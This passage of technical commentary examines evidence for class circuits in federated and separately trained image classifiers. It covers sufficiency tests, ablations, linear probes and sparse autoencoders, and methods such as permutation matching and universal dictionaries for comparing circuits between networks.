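Haseeb and colleagues note that the averaged model overlaps more with the clients (0.55) than the clients do with each other (0.45), and take this as a sign that it inherits part of their structure. It probably does, but it may inherit only what all the clients have in common. Suppose each client's circuit has 37 channels, of which 23 are common to all clients and 14 are its own. Two clients then have an IoU of $23/51 = 0.45$. An averaged model that kept only the 23 common channels would have an IoU of $23/37 = 0.62$ with each client, even though it had lost all the channels specific to individual clients.

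### A cat circuit in a model that never answers "cat"

The most surprising result is for classes that the averaged model no longer recognises. The table lists the classes from best to worst recognised after round 100 on uneven data. It gives each class's circuit size and the percentage accuracy on that class for the averaged model, the model without the circuit, and the circuit alone.

| Class | Channels in circuit | Averaged model | Circuit removed | Circuit only |
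|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 42 | 82.1 | 28.0 | 100.0 |
| Ship | 36 | 81.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Truck | 46 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Frog | 24 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Dog | 26 | 53.4 | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| Automobile | 47 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Horse | 30 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Airplane | 43 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| Deer | 32 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Cat | 41 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The averaged model labels no cats correctly, but a 41-channel circuit from the same model labels them all correctly. Haseeb and colleagues conclude that the model still contains working circuits for classes it can no longer label correctly.

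The circuit is not faithful, because it disagrees with the averaged model on every image of a cat. That alone doesn't refute their conclusion, which is about a mechanism that the model has but doesn't use. But 100% sufficiency isn't good evidence for such a mechanism, since a circuit that always outputs "cat" would score the same. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the search or the test penalised the circuit for classifying a truck as a cat.

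The test used only images of the target class, because it measures accuracy on that class alone. For the search, Haseeb and colleagues built a pool of training images with up to 1,024 from each of the ten classes. They don't specify whether the search for the "cat" circuit uses the whole pool or only the cat images, but it should be possible to check this in their released code.

The searches probably used only images of the target class, or else a yes-or-no loss that the paper does not describe. If they had used images of all ten classes with the ordinary cross-entropy, every search would have optimized for the same ten-class classifier. This is very unlikely, because sufficiencies of 99.9% or more for every class would require an almost perfect classifier inside a model with 43.1% accuracy. If the search for "cat" used only cat images, always answering "cat" would give the lowest possible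 cross-entropy, and the penalty would then favour whichever small set of channels achieves this.

The uniform scores also suggest false positives. When Haseeb and colleagues trained a new output layer on all of this model's features, it reached 64.7% accuracy. Ten circuits with less than 11% of the channels each are unlikely to recognise nearly every image of their class without also accepting many others. Running each circuit on the 9,000 test images from other classes would show how many it wrongly accepts.

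In the residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the four least accurate classes (cat, deer, horse and airplane) have the four largest circuits, with 51 to 88 channels, while the other six have 23 to 44. This may be another hint that the search has to build more of the function itself when the model provides less of it, but the evidence is weak because the main network shows no such pattern.

The first version of the study, posted in December 2025, used MNIST and reached a more negative conclusion. It applied each client's own mask to the averaged weights instead of searching again. For a digit that all the clients had seen, accuracy stayed at 100%. For digits that only one client had seen, accuracy fluctuated and often collapsed. When each client had two digits and 95% of the weights were zero, three of the six circuits had failed by the last round, compared with one when 99.5% were zero. Haseeb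 and colleagues then called this "circuit collapse". The two versions don't necessarily contradict each other, since a new search could find a circuit that had moved to other channels, where the old mask would miss it. A new search would also succeed if it built a circuit that had never been there, and the 2026 experiments don't distinguish between these cases.

### Searches that succeed on a nonsense task

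Evidence from language models shows that this worry is realistic. A researcher replicated Gao and colleagues' method on small models and confirmed that weight-sparse training usually gives smaller circuits, and that they look interpretable. But the circuits often did not match what the full model was doing.

In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", and a circuit of about ten nodes was enough to do this accurately. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" for men and "when" for women. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The larger size is slightly reassuring, though 30 nodes is still very few.

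Another task was choosing "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The two people in the discovery set always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model did not depend on this shortcut, since it was right in 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender. Of 100 circuits the researcher found from different random starts, 77 did well on the original sentences, but many of those 77 gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched. Individual neurons could also change their role. For example, one was strongly active only on male names in the full model, but only on female names in the circuit.

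These are failures of the search, and they don't show whether weight-sparse training itself is useful. They also occurred in transformers, where a normalisation step can amplify whatever signal survives the pruning.

The same check would be easy to run on CIFAR-10 by training the gates to make the averaged model label every cat "truck" and every ship "frog". If 40 channels are enough for that too, 100% sufficiency for "cat" is not evidence that a cat circuit survived. The original search is already quite close to a nonsense task in a model that labels no cats correctly.

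### What removing the circuit shows

Haseeb and colleagues define necessity as the accuracy that remains after removing the circuit, so a low number means the circuit matters. The first section uses necessity to mean the accuracy lost. By that definition, it is 81 points for ships and 0 for cats and deer. The 0.0% accuracy for cats after removal is uninformative because the model recognised no cats before removal either.

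Accuracy drops sharply on the seven classes where the model had at least 20% accuracy, and on six of them it falls to 0.1% or less when between 5% and 10% of the model's channels are removed. Each removed set clearly includes channels that the network needs, but perhaps not only for that class. The ship circuit, for example, may contain early edge and colour detectors that the network also needs for frogs. Measuring accuracy on the other nine classes would test this, and removing the same number of random channels from each layer would show how fragile the network is in general.

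Birds are the exception, keeping 28.0% accuracy in the main network and 17.3% in the residual one after their circuit is removed. The networks may have another way of recognising birds. But a badly damaged network still has to output some label, and if it often outputs "bird" whatever the image shows, it will get some birds right by default. Fashion-MNIST shows a similar contrast. With the circuit for each class removed, the main network still correctly classifies 85.8% of ankle boots and 81.3% of bags, but no trousers or coats. Counting how often the damaged networks output each label would distinguish between these explanations.

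In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured the specificity of circuits for six tasks in five language models. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when the circuit for task $B$ is gone, their specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

The sum runs over the other five tasks. A gap near zero means that a task depends no more on its own circuit than on the other tasks' circuits.

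When the units were whole attention heads and fully connected blocks, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. With single neurons as units, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. On most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and blocks still did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition, so these circuits would have passed an ordinary test of necessity with a random control despite not being specific.

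Overlap between circuits explains most of the difference. With the first method, the larger-unit circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while neuron circuits hardly overlapped except for two closely related tasks. But the neuron circuits were less consistent from one example to the next. At the median, 3.9% of the neurons in an example's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task, compared with 88.6% for the larger units.

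Li and Subramani also removed only the larger units that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. Removing them usually damaged other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained them. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while other tasks lost 25%. A low IoU between the cat and ship circuits therefore would not by itself show that the channels outside the overlap are specific to either class.

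A channel in a small convolutional network isn't much like an attention head, so we can't use these numbers to predict what would happen on CIFAR-10. But the specificity gap would be easy to calculate there. Haseeb and colleagues already have ten circuits in each averaged model, so they could remove the ship circuit, count how many trucks the model still classifies correctly, and do the same for the other pairs.

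Li and Subramani's results also suggest that circuits from different searches may not be comparable. For the same task in the same model, their two methods found larger-unit circuits with an IoU of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that a single method found for different tasks. Haseeb and colleagues avoid this problem within each set of models by using the same search for every client.

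### Evidence that does not depend on the gates

Experiments that keep every channel give better evidence that class information remains after averaging. In a linear probe, Haseeb and colleagues freeze the averaged model up to its output layer and train a new linear layer on the activations, using the full training set. In a smaller version, they retrain the existing output layer for five passes over only 20 images per class. The table gives percent accuracy over all ten classes.

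| Network | Averaged model, uneven data | New linear layer | Output layer retrained on 200 images | New linear layer, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, main network | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 | 68.5 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 34.2 | 49.4 | 42.9 | 54.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, main network | 76.7 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 91.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, residual | 72.4 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 86.5 |

In the main CIFAR-10 network, uneven data lowered accuracy by 25 points, but with new linear layers the gap between even and uneven data is only 4 points. With even data, the new layer barely improves on the old one (68.5% against 68.3%), so the gain with uneven data isn't a general effect of extra training of the output layer. Retraining on only 200 images recovers less accuracy, but still some. With even data, the same retraining lowers accuracy slightly, to 65.9%.

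The dense control shows the same pattern less strongly. Uneven data lowered its accuracy from 74.2% to 49.9%, and a new linear layer raised it to 65.8%, still about 8 points below the original. Some useful features seem to be lost, or at least harder to read.

These averages don't show how well the probe recognises cats. A linear probe that recognised 72% of the images in the other nine classes and no cats at all would also score about 65%. This is unlikely, but Haseeb and colleagues could easily rule it out by reporting the probe's accuracy for each class. The same probe on an untrained network would also be a useful baseline, because even random convolutional features carry some information about the label.

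Their other test uses a universal sparse autoencoder, which learns one dictionary of 2,048 patterns for two models at once. Each model has its own encoder, which describes the model's activations as a combination of a few patterns, and its own decoder, which turns such a combination back into activations. One can encode the activations of the model trained on uneven data, decode them with the decoder of the model trained on even data, and check whether that second model's output layer can use the result to classify images.

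The translation worked for the main CIFAR-10 network. Features translated from the model trained on uneven data gave 59.0% accuracy with the output layer of the model trained on even data, close to the 64.2% for that model's own features after they went through the dictionary and back. The other direction gave only 36.5%, but the model trained on uneven data reached only 40.5% on its own features. The low accuracy appears to come mainly from that model's output layer, which does badly with either set of features, while the other output layer does fairly well with both. The dense networks gave a similar result, with 67.6% in the first direction and 46.3% in the second.

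Haseeb and colleagues trained the dictionary on both models' activations for the same test images, which made the translation easier because the dictionary could learn how one model's response to an image predicts the other's. The translation's success shows that the information is still present, but it is weaker evidence that the two models organise it alike. Training one dictionary for both models also partly explains the number of shared patterns, which was 1,868 of 2,048 for the residual network on CIFAR-10.

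The two models' coordinates are very different. The output layer of the model trained on even data was only 12.7% accurate on the other model's untranslated activations, barely better than guessing. A linear mapping between the two sets of activations raised accuracy to 66.3%. That mapping had a lot of freedom to fit because it used 2,048 components, but in the residual network, a mapping with only 128 components raised accuracy from 11.6% to 50.3%. Clients in one federation start each round from the same point, whereas these two averaged models trained apart for 100 rounds, so an IoU between their cat circuits would compare channels that no longer correspond.

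## Comparing circuits between separately trained networks

The channels of a layer have no natural order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe a reordering of layer $\ell$ by a permutation matrix $P$, a grid of zeros and ones that shuffles a list. It acts in three places:

$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

Reordering a layer's filters and biases, and the next layer's weights to match, does not change the function the network computes. VGG-16 has about $10^{35160}$ such orderings, and only the random seed determines which one training produces.

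Suppose network A has four channels before its output layer, and network B is a copy with the channels in a different order.

| Channel | Network A responds to | A's weight for "cat" | Network B responds to | B's weight for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fur | 1 | wheels | 0 |
| 2 | whiskers | 2 | windows | 0 |
| 3 | wheels | 0 | fur | 1 |
| 4 | windows | 0 | whiskers | 2 |

If a photograph of a cat gives 3 for fur and 2 for whiskers, both networks compute a "cat" score of 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. The cat circuit consists of channels 1 and 2 in network A and channels 3 and 4 in network B. The two sets share no channel numbers, so their IoU is 0 even though the circuit is the same. Of the 24 possible orders of B's four channels, four give an IoU of 0, sixteen give 0.33 and four give 1, so the IoU depends entirely on how the channels are shuffled.

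The federated clients of Haseeb and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they restart from the same averaged weights in every round. Without that shared starting point, their IoUs of 0.45 to 0.80 would be hard to explain. Channels can still swap roles, though, which could account for some of the disagreement between clients. Two networks that start from different random weights have no corresponding channels to begin with.

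### How far one network disagrees with itself

It makes sense to search one network twice before comparing it with another. If two searches for "cat" in the same network overlap by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.55 between two networks is almost as high as can be expected. If the repeated searches overlap by 0.93, as the weight masks for pairs of classes did, an overlap of 0.55 indicates a real difference between the networks.

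The second search should use new images as well as a new random seed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a leading gradient method for language models finds a different circuit when it is given a new batch from the same distribution or when the prompts are reworded.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* repeated its circuit extractions with the images in a different order and found a reliability of 0.89, over six classes, for the changes in circuit size caused by pruning. This is evidence about the stability of size only. Two circuits of the same size can have no parts in common, so it doesn't show whether the searches picked the same parts.

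As with the vision-transformer circuits, repeats may find different circuits because the search had too few images or because the network contains several circuits that do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two circuits in a language model that both identify the indirect object of a sentence with perfect accuracy but have an IoU of 4.1%. If image classifiers also contain such different circuits for the same job, two separately trained networks could have identical sets of cat circuits while the searches return different members. High overlap between repeats doesn't rule this out, because a search can consistently favor one of the alternatives.

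One possible workaround is to keep only the parts that appear in every repeat. Anani and colleagues did roughly this for their ImageNet circuits and proved that the result stays the same under a limited number of changes to the discovery set. But the stable part may not be enough to do the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for one task, using three repeated draws for each of five input groups in each of five models. The connections common to a model's circuits kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b, one of the larger ones. The connections specific to one input group had 0% accuracy on their own, so the common connections were necessary but often far from sufficient.

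### Matching the channels

The most direct remedy is to match the channels in B to those in A and renumber B accordingly before computing the IoU. Ainsworth and colleagues give three ways to find the matching.

Activation matching runs the same images through both networks. If $a^A_i$ and $a^B_i$ are the lists of a layer's activations on input $i$, it looks for the reordering of B that brings them closest together:

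$$P_\ell = \arg\min_{P}\sum_i \lVert a^A_i - P\,a^B_i\rVert^2$$

Each channel must get exactly one partner, so the best partner for one channel may have to go to another. The table shows invented correlations between three channels of each network.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Taking the highest correlation first would pair A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, which leaves A2 with B2 and a total of 1.5. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead gives 2.0. Finding the pairing with the highest total is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching by correlation worked as well as matching by distance.

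Weight matching needs no images. Two first-layer filters with nearly equal weights detect nearly the same thing, so one can compare their weights directly. In later layers, a filter's weights are listed in the order of the previous layer's channels, so each layer's matching depends on its neighbours'. Finding the best matching for all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Ainsworth and colleagues instead fix the matchings for every layer but one, solve the assignment problem for that layer, and repeat with other layers until nothing changes. This takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

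Their third method starts from the weight matching and adjusts the reordering by gradient descent, so that the average of the two networks has a low loss. It uses the same straight-through trick that is used for masks. It gives the best results but takes much more computing power.

To test a matching, Ainsworth and colleagues mix the weights of A and the reordered B in every proportion $\lambda$ and measure the loss barrier:

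$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\,\pi(\Theta_B)\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for all the weights of a network and $\pi$ for the reordering. If the two networks have losses of 0.30 and 0.32 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.81, the barrier is 0.50, the difference between 0.81 and the two networks' average loss of 0.31. Mixing two networks whose channels don't correspond produces filters that are half wheel detector and half fur detector, and the loss rises sharply. A barrier of zero suggests that matched channels are close to interchangeable.

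On MNIST, all three methods reduced the barrier between independently trained networks to zero. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 at their ordinary widths still had a barrier after weight matching. The barrier shrank as Ainsworth and colleagues added channels, and it reached zero for wide ResNets. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

The networks can be trained on somewhat different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on 20% of the CIFAR-100 images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the last 50, and another on the remaining images. The network they made by matching and merging the two had a lower test loss than either, but not a higher accuracy.

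None of these experiments extracted circuits, but the step from a matching to a circuit comparison is short. One renumbers B's cat circuit and computes the IoU layer by layer. Two baselines then help to interpret it. The upper one is the overlap between repeated searches in the same network, and the lower one is the overlap between A's cat circuit and B's circuits for the other nine labels. With both, one can calculate

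$$\frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{between}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{other labels}}}{\text{IoU}_{\text{repeat}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{other labels}}}$$

If the cat circuits of A and B overlap by 0.45, repeated searches by 0.65 and circuits for different labels by 0.25, the result is 0.5. The two networks then share about half of the label-specific overlap that the search could have detected. (This ratio is a suggestion, not an established measure.)

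A comparison of language models shows why the lower baseline matters. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) matches features by the correlation of their activations and computes the IoU of two models' connections. The IoU for GPT-2 and Pythia was 0.71 on modular arithmetic and 0.54 on factual questions. For two sizes of Llama, it was 0.82 and 0.74, respectively. To tell how much of the 0.71 is specific to arithmetic, we would need to know how much GPT-2's arithmetic circuit overlaps with Pythia's circuit for factual questions.

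The method for matching channels between networks should not use the circuits being compared. Haseeb and colleagues suggest aligning the clients' channels before averaging, with circuit IoU as a natural objective. This may well improve the averaged model, but the IoU would no longer be evidence of similarity, because if two circuits each keep ten channels per layer, some reordering of the channels always makes them overlap exactly.

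### When channels have no partner

Assignment matches every channel to another, even when no good match exists. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of independently trained networks, found that only some features appear reliably in several networks. It also found that groups of units span the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, even though the individual units differ.

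For example, network A may have one channel for fur, $f$, and one for ears, $e$, while network B's two channels carry $f+e$ and $f+2e$. The next layer in B can recover the ears by subtracting the first value from the second, so both networks have the same information. But if A's circuit uses only fur, it contains one channel and B's contains two, so the IoU can't exceed 0.5 however the channels are matched.

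A ReLU network also computes the same function if one doubles a filter's weights and bias and halves the weights applied to its channel. This rescaling changes the distances between weights but not the correlations between channels. Ainsworth and colleagues mention rescaling and moving a feature to another layer as symmetries that reordering can't handle. They suspect that such symmetries, or a failure to find the right reordering, explain the barriers between narrow networks. This is a concern for most experiments on class circuits, which use classifiers of ordinary width. A low IoU after matching might mean that two networks recognise cats differently, or just that their channels don't correspond one to one. Reporting how well each matched pair of channels correlates would at least show where the matching is poor.

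For more than two networks, the method of Ainsworth and colleagues matches each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that averaging unmatched networks generally gives a bad network, so there is no reason to match anything to it. The paper instead merges models in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, so eight models take three rounds. Comparing circuits doesn't require a merged model, so it would be simpler to match each pair of networks directly and check that matching A to C through B gives the same partners as matching A to C directly.

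A looser alternative is to transfer a circuit from one network to another and test whether it works there. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns a matrix that converts the importance scores of one language model's components into predicted scores for another's, then evaluates the predicted circuit in the second model the same way as a circuit found there by search. Components don't need to be matched one to one, and the models may differ in size. However, training the matrix involves intervening in the second model, so part of the apparent transfer could be the result of a new search. Testing the matrix on labels not used to train it would distinguish transfer from search.

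### One dictionary for several models

Giving the models a common set of features also avoids the numbering problem. Haseeb and colleagues did this for two CIFAR-10 networks with a universal sparse autoencoder. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and applied it to three large vision transformers: DinoV2, trained without labels; SigLIP, trained on images with captions; and ViT, trained on ImageNet labels.

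In each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random and takes its last-layer activations $A^{(i)}$ for a batch of images. The model's own encoder turns them into a code, in which all but the $K$ largest values become zero:

$$Z = \text{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big)$$

The decoders $D^{(j)}$ of all $M$ models then try to reconstruct their models' activations from this one code, and the loss adds up the errors:

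$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\rVert_F$$

The training step then updates the encoder and decoder of model $i$. A code from SigLIP has to reconstruct the activations of DinoV2 and ViT as well as SigLIP's own, so entry 100 in the dictionary, for example, must stand for roughly the same thing in all three models. The dictionary has 6,144 entries, which Thasarathan and colleagues call concepts.

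Codes from each model explained some of the variation in every other model's activations, though less than in the model's own. To find out which concepts the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often each concept is active in each model. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of those activations, the firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\ln p_i$$

The score is 1 if a concept is active equally often in all three models, 0 if it is active in only one, and $\ln 2/\ln 3 = 0.63$ if it is active equally often in two and never in the third. More than 1,000 concepts had scores close to 1, and a second group had scores near 0.6. Few had scores close to 0, although some concepts for perspective and depth, such as lines that converge on a vanishing point, were specific to DinoV2.

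Entropy alone is a weak test, because a concept that is active on dogs in one model and equally often on trucks in the other two would also score 1. A stricter measure is the proportion of co-firing, which is the share of a concept's activations in one model that occur on image patches where the concept is also active in the other two. It averaged 27% for DinoV2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT, and only about the first 100 concepts exceeded 50%. The amount of overlap reported depends heavily on the threshold for "shared". In the main CIFAR-10 network, Haseeb and colleagues counted 2,021 of 2,048 patterns as shared, but a pattern qualified if it was noticeably active in both models, even on different images.

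Thasarathan and colleagues also conclude that the most important concepts are the most universal. Among concepts with at least 1,000 co-firings, the number of co-firings had a correlation of 0.89 with importance. Part of this correlation probably comes from their measure of importance, which depends on a concept's average activation. A concept that is active on many patches tends to have both a high average and many chances to co-fire. The correlation between importance and the proportion of co-firing would be less affected by this.

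A joint dictionary can miss features that only one model has, since a concept that helps reconstruct the activations of three models reduces the loss more than one that helps with a single model. It may also combine features that are only correlated. For a concept that activates on brown grass, images generated to activate it strongly in each model sometimes contained birds. When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the joint dictionary with dictionaries they had trained on each model separately, only 38% of the concepts had a close counterpart for ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP. They interpret the rest as a sign that joint training discovers new shared concepts. It could equally mean that requiring the models to share concepts changes what the dictionary learns.

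*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses the first problem by setting aside 5% of a joint dictionary for features that belong to only one of two language models. It also tests whether the shared part is aligned by using the dictionary to translate a direction that makes Llama more sycophantic into a direction for Qwen. The translated direction had a very similar effect on Qwen. This kind of intervention is better evidence of alignment than reconstruction is, and one could try it on image classifiers by translating the direction that raises the "cat" score.

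### From shared features to shared computation

A universal autoencoder covers one layer, so it can show that two models both represent fur, but not whether they compute it the same way or use it to recognise cats. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to whole circuits, which they call Universal Circuits.

Universal Circuits build on the cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a later step, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, according to a Transformer Circuits Thread note on related methods. *Circuit Tracing* uses the cross-layer version to replace a language model's fully connected blocks with sparse, more interpretable features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of several later ones, so one can trace a computation through the network feature by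 feature. Universal Circuits share these features between two models as well as across layers. One part of the loss encourages sparsity, to make the features interpretable, and another encourages the model's final output to stay the same, to make the circuit faithful.

Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained Universal Circuits on pairs of large vision models. For each pair, they pruned both models' circuits for a class such as "rabbit" and took the features that remained in both. This intersection usually had a few hundred features and alone gave 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other universal features were in only one model's circuit, which the researchers attribute to the models weighting shared concepts differently. They also transferred a class from one model to the other without any gradient steps in the receiving model.

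This is the most direct evidence so far that separately trained vision models share circuits for a class. The result also shows how circuits can have a modest IoU but largely shared function. If two circuits share 300 features and another 300 appear in only one of them, the IoU is 0.5, yet the shared features can account for nearly all of the circuits' function. In the language models studied in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the shared part often accounted for much less.

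The 89–98% is relative to the full circuit, not the original model, so if a full circuit recognised 80% of rabbits, the intersection would recognise 71–78%. Two familiar checks apply to the intersection. One is how often it outputs "rabbit" for other images, and the other is whether the features shared by one model's rabbit circuit and the other's truck circuit perform as well. If the receiving model's own features carry out the transferred computation, the class transfer could be more informative than the module transplants between CIFAR-10 networks, which only combined the networks' outputs.

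The method could also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose model A recognises a rabbit's ear in three steps and model B does it in two different steps. A cross-layer feature can skip the intermediate steps and write its result directly into a late layer, and a sparsity penalty favours this because fewer features are active. Both models might then appear to have the same one-step circuit. An experimenter could rule this out by removing the corresponding parts of the original models and checking that the intermediate layers change as the circuit predicts.

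### Comparing overlaps instead of channels

Researchers can also compare two networks without matching their channels. Within each network, they compute the IoU between every pair of class circuits, which gives 45 values for ten classes. These IoUs are meaningful because channel numbers are consistent within a single network. They then correlate the 45 values from network A with the 45 from network B.

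Here is an example with three classes and eight channels.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Dog circuit | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Ship circuit | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| IoU of cat and dog | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| IoU of cat and ship | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0/8 = 0 |
| IoU of dog and ship | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

When channels are matched by number, the two networks' cat circuits have an IoU of 0, and so do their dog circuits. But the overlaps between the three pairs of circuits within each network have a correlation of 0.98 across the two networks, because in both networks the cat and dog circuits overlap the most and the cat and ship circuits the least. Three pairs are far too few to conclude anything, since two random rankings of three pairs agree completely one time in six.

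No published study seems to have compared class circuits between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. The procedure here is adapted from representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar a system's responses to each pair of images are, then checks whether another system shows the same pattern of similarities. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) applied a related measure to whole layers. Early layers were similar between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on CIFAR-100, but much less similar between trained and untrained networks.

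The parts of such a comparison exist in separate papers. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) computed the overlap between the connections that matter for each pair of digits in LeNet, a small convolutional network. The overlap averaged about 0.5 and was highest, at 0.6, for 5 and 8. *DRNet* made a similar table for the important channels of MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) computed the rank correlation between networks' tables of mistakes and a table of human judgements, which is the same type of comparison but uses confusions instead of circuits.

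A high correlation on CIFAR-10 could come largely from the division of its classes into six animals and four vehicles. *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (2023) found that a range of networks mostly confused animals with other animals and vehicles with other vehicles. Circuits may well follow the same division. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 21 are within a group and 24 are between groups. Suppose the average IoU is 0.6 within groups and 0.3 between them, and each pair also varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently in the two networks. The division contributes a variance of $0.3^2 \times \frac{21}{45} \times \frac{24}{45} = 0.022$ and the independent variation contributes 0.010, so the expected correlation is $0.022/0.032$, or about 0.7, even though the networks have nothing in common beyond separating animals from vehicles. Correlating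 only the 15 pairs of animals would remove this effect.

The 45 values aren't independent, since each class appears in nine of them, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of the correlation. Repeatedly shuffling the ten class names in one network and recalculating the correlation gives a better estimate of what chance would produce. Subtracting each pair's chance-level IoU before calculating the correlation would also help, because a "bird" circuit that is large in both networks could make the tables similar through its size alone.

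Even a convincing correlation between two networks' IoU tables is weak evidence that their circuits use the same mechanism. One network's cat and dog circuits may share fur detectors while the other's share ear detectors, yet both pairs could have an IoU of 0.6. The tables can also differ when the circuits use the same evidence, if one network has a single fur detector for both animals and the other has a separate copy for each.

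Noise from the search lowers the correlation between networks, so repeated searches are needed here too. If tables from repeated searches correlate at $r_A$ in one network and $r_B$ in the other, two networks with identical underlying patterns would on average correlate at only about $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. When repeated searches correlate at 0.8 in both networks, this expected maximum is 0.8, so a measured correlation of 0.7 between the networks would be close to full agreement. When they correlate at 0.95, a measured 0.7 would leave a clear difference that search noise doesn't explain.
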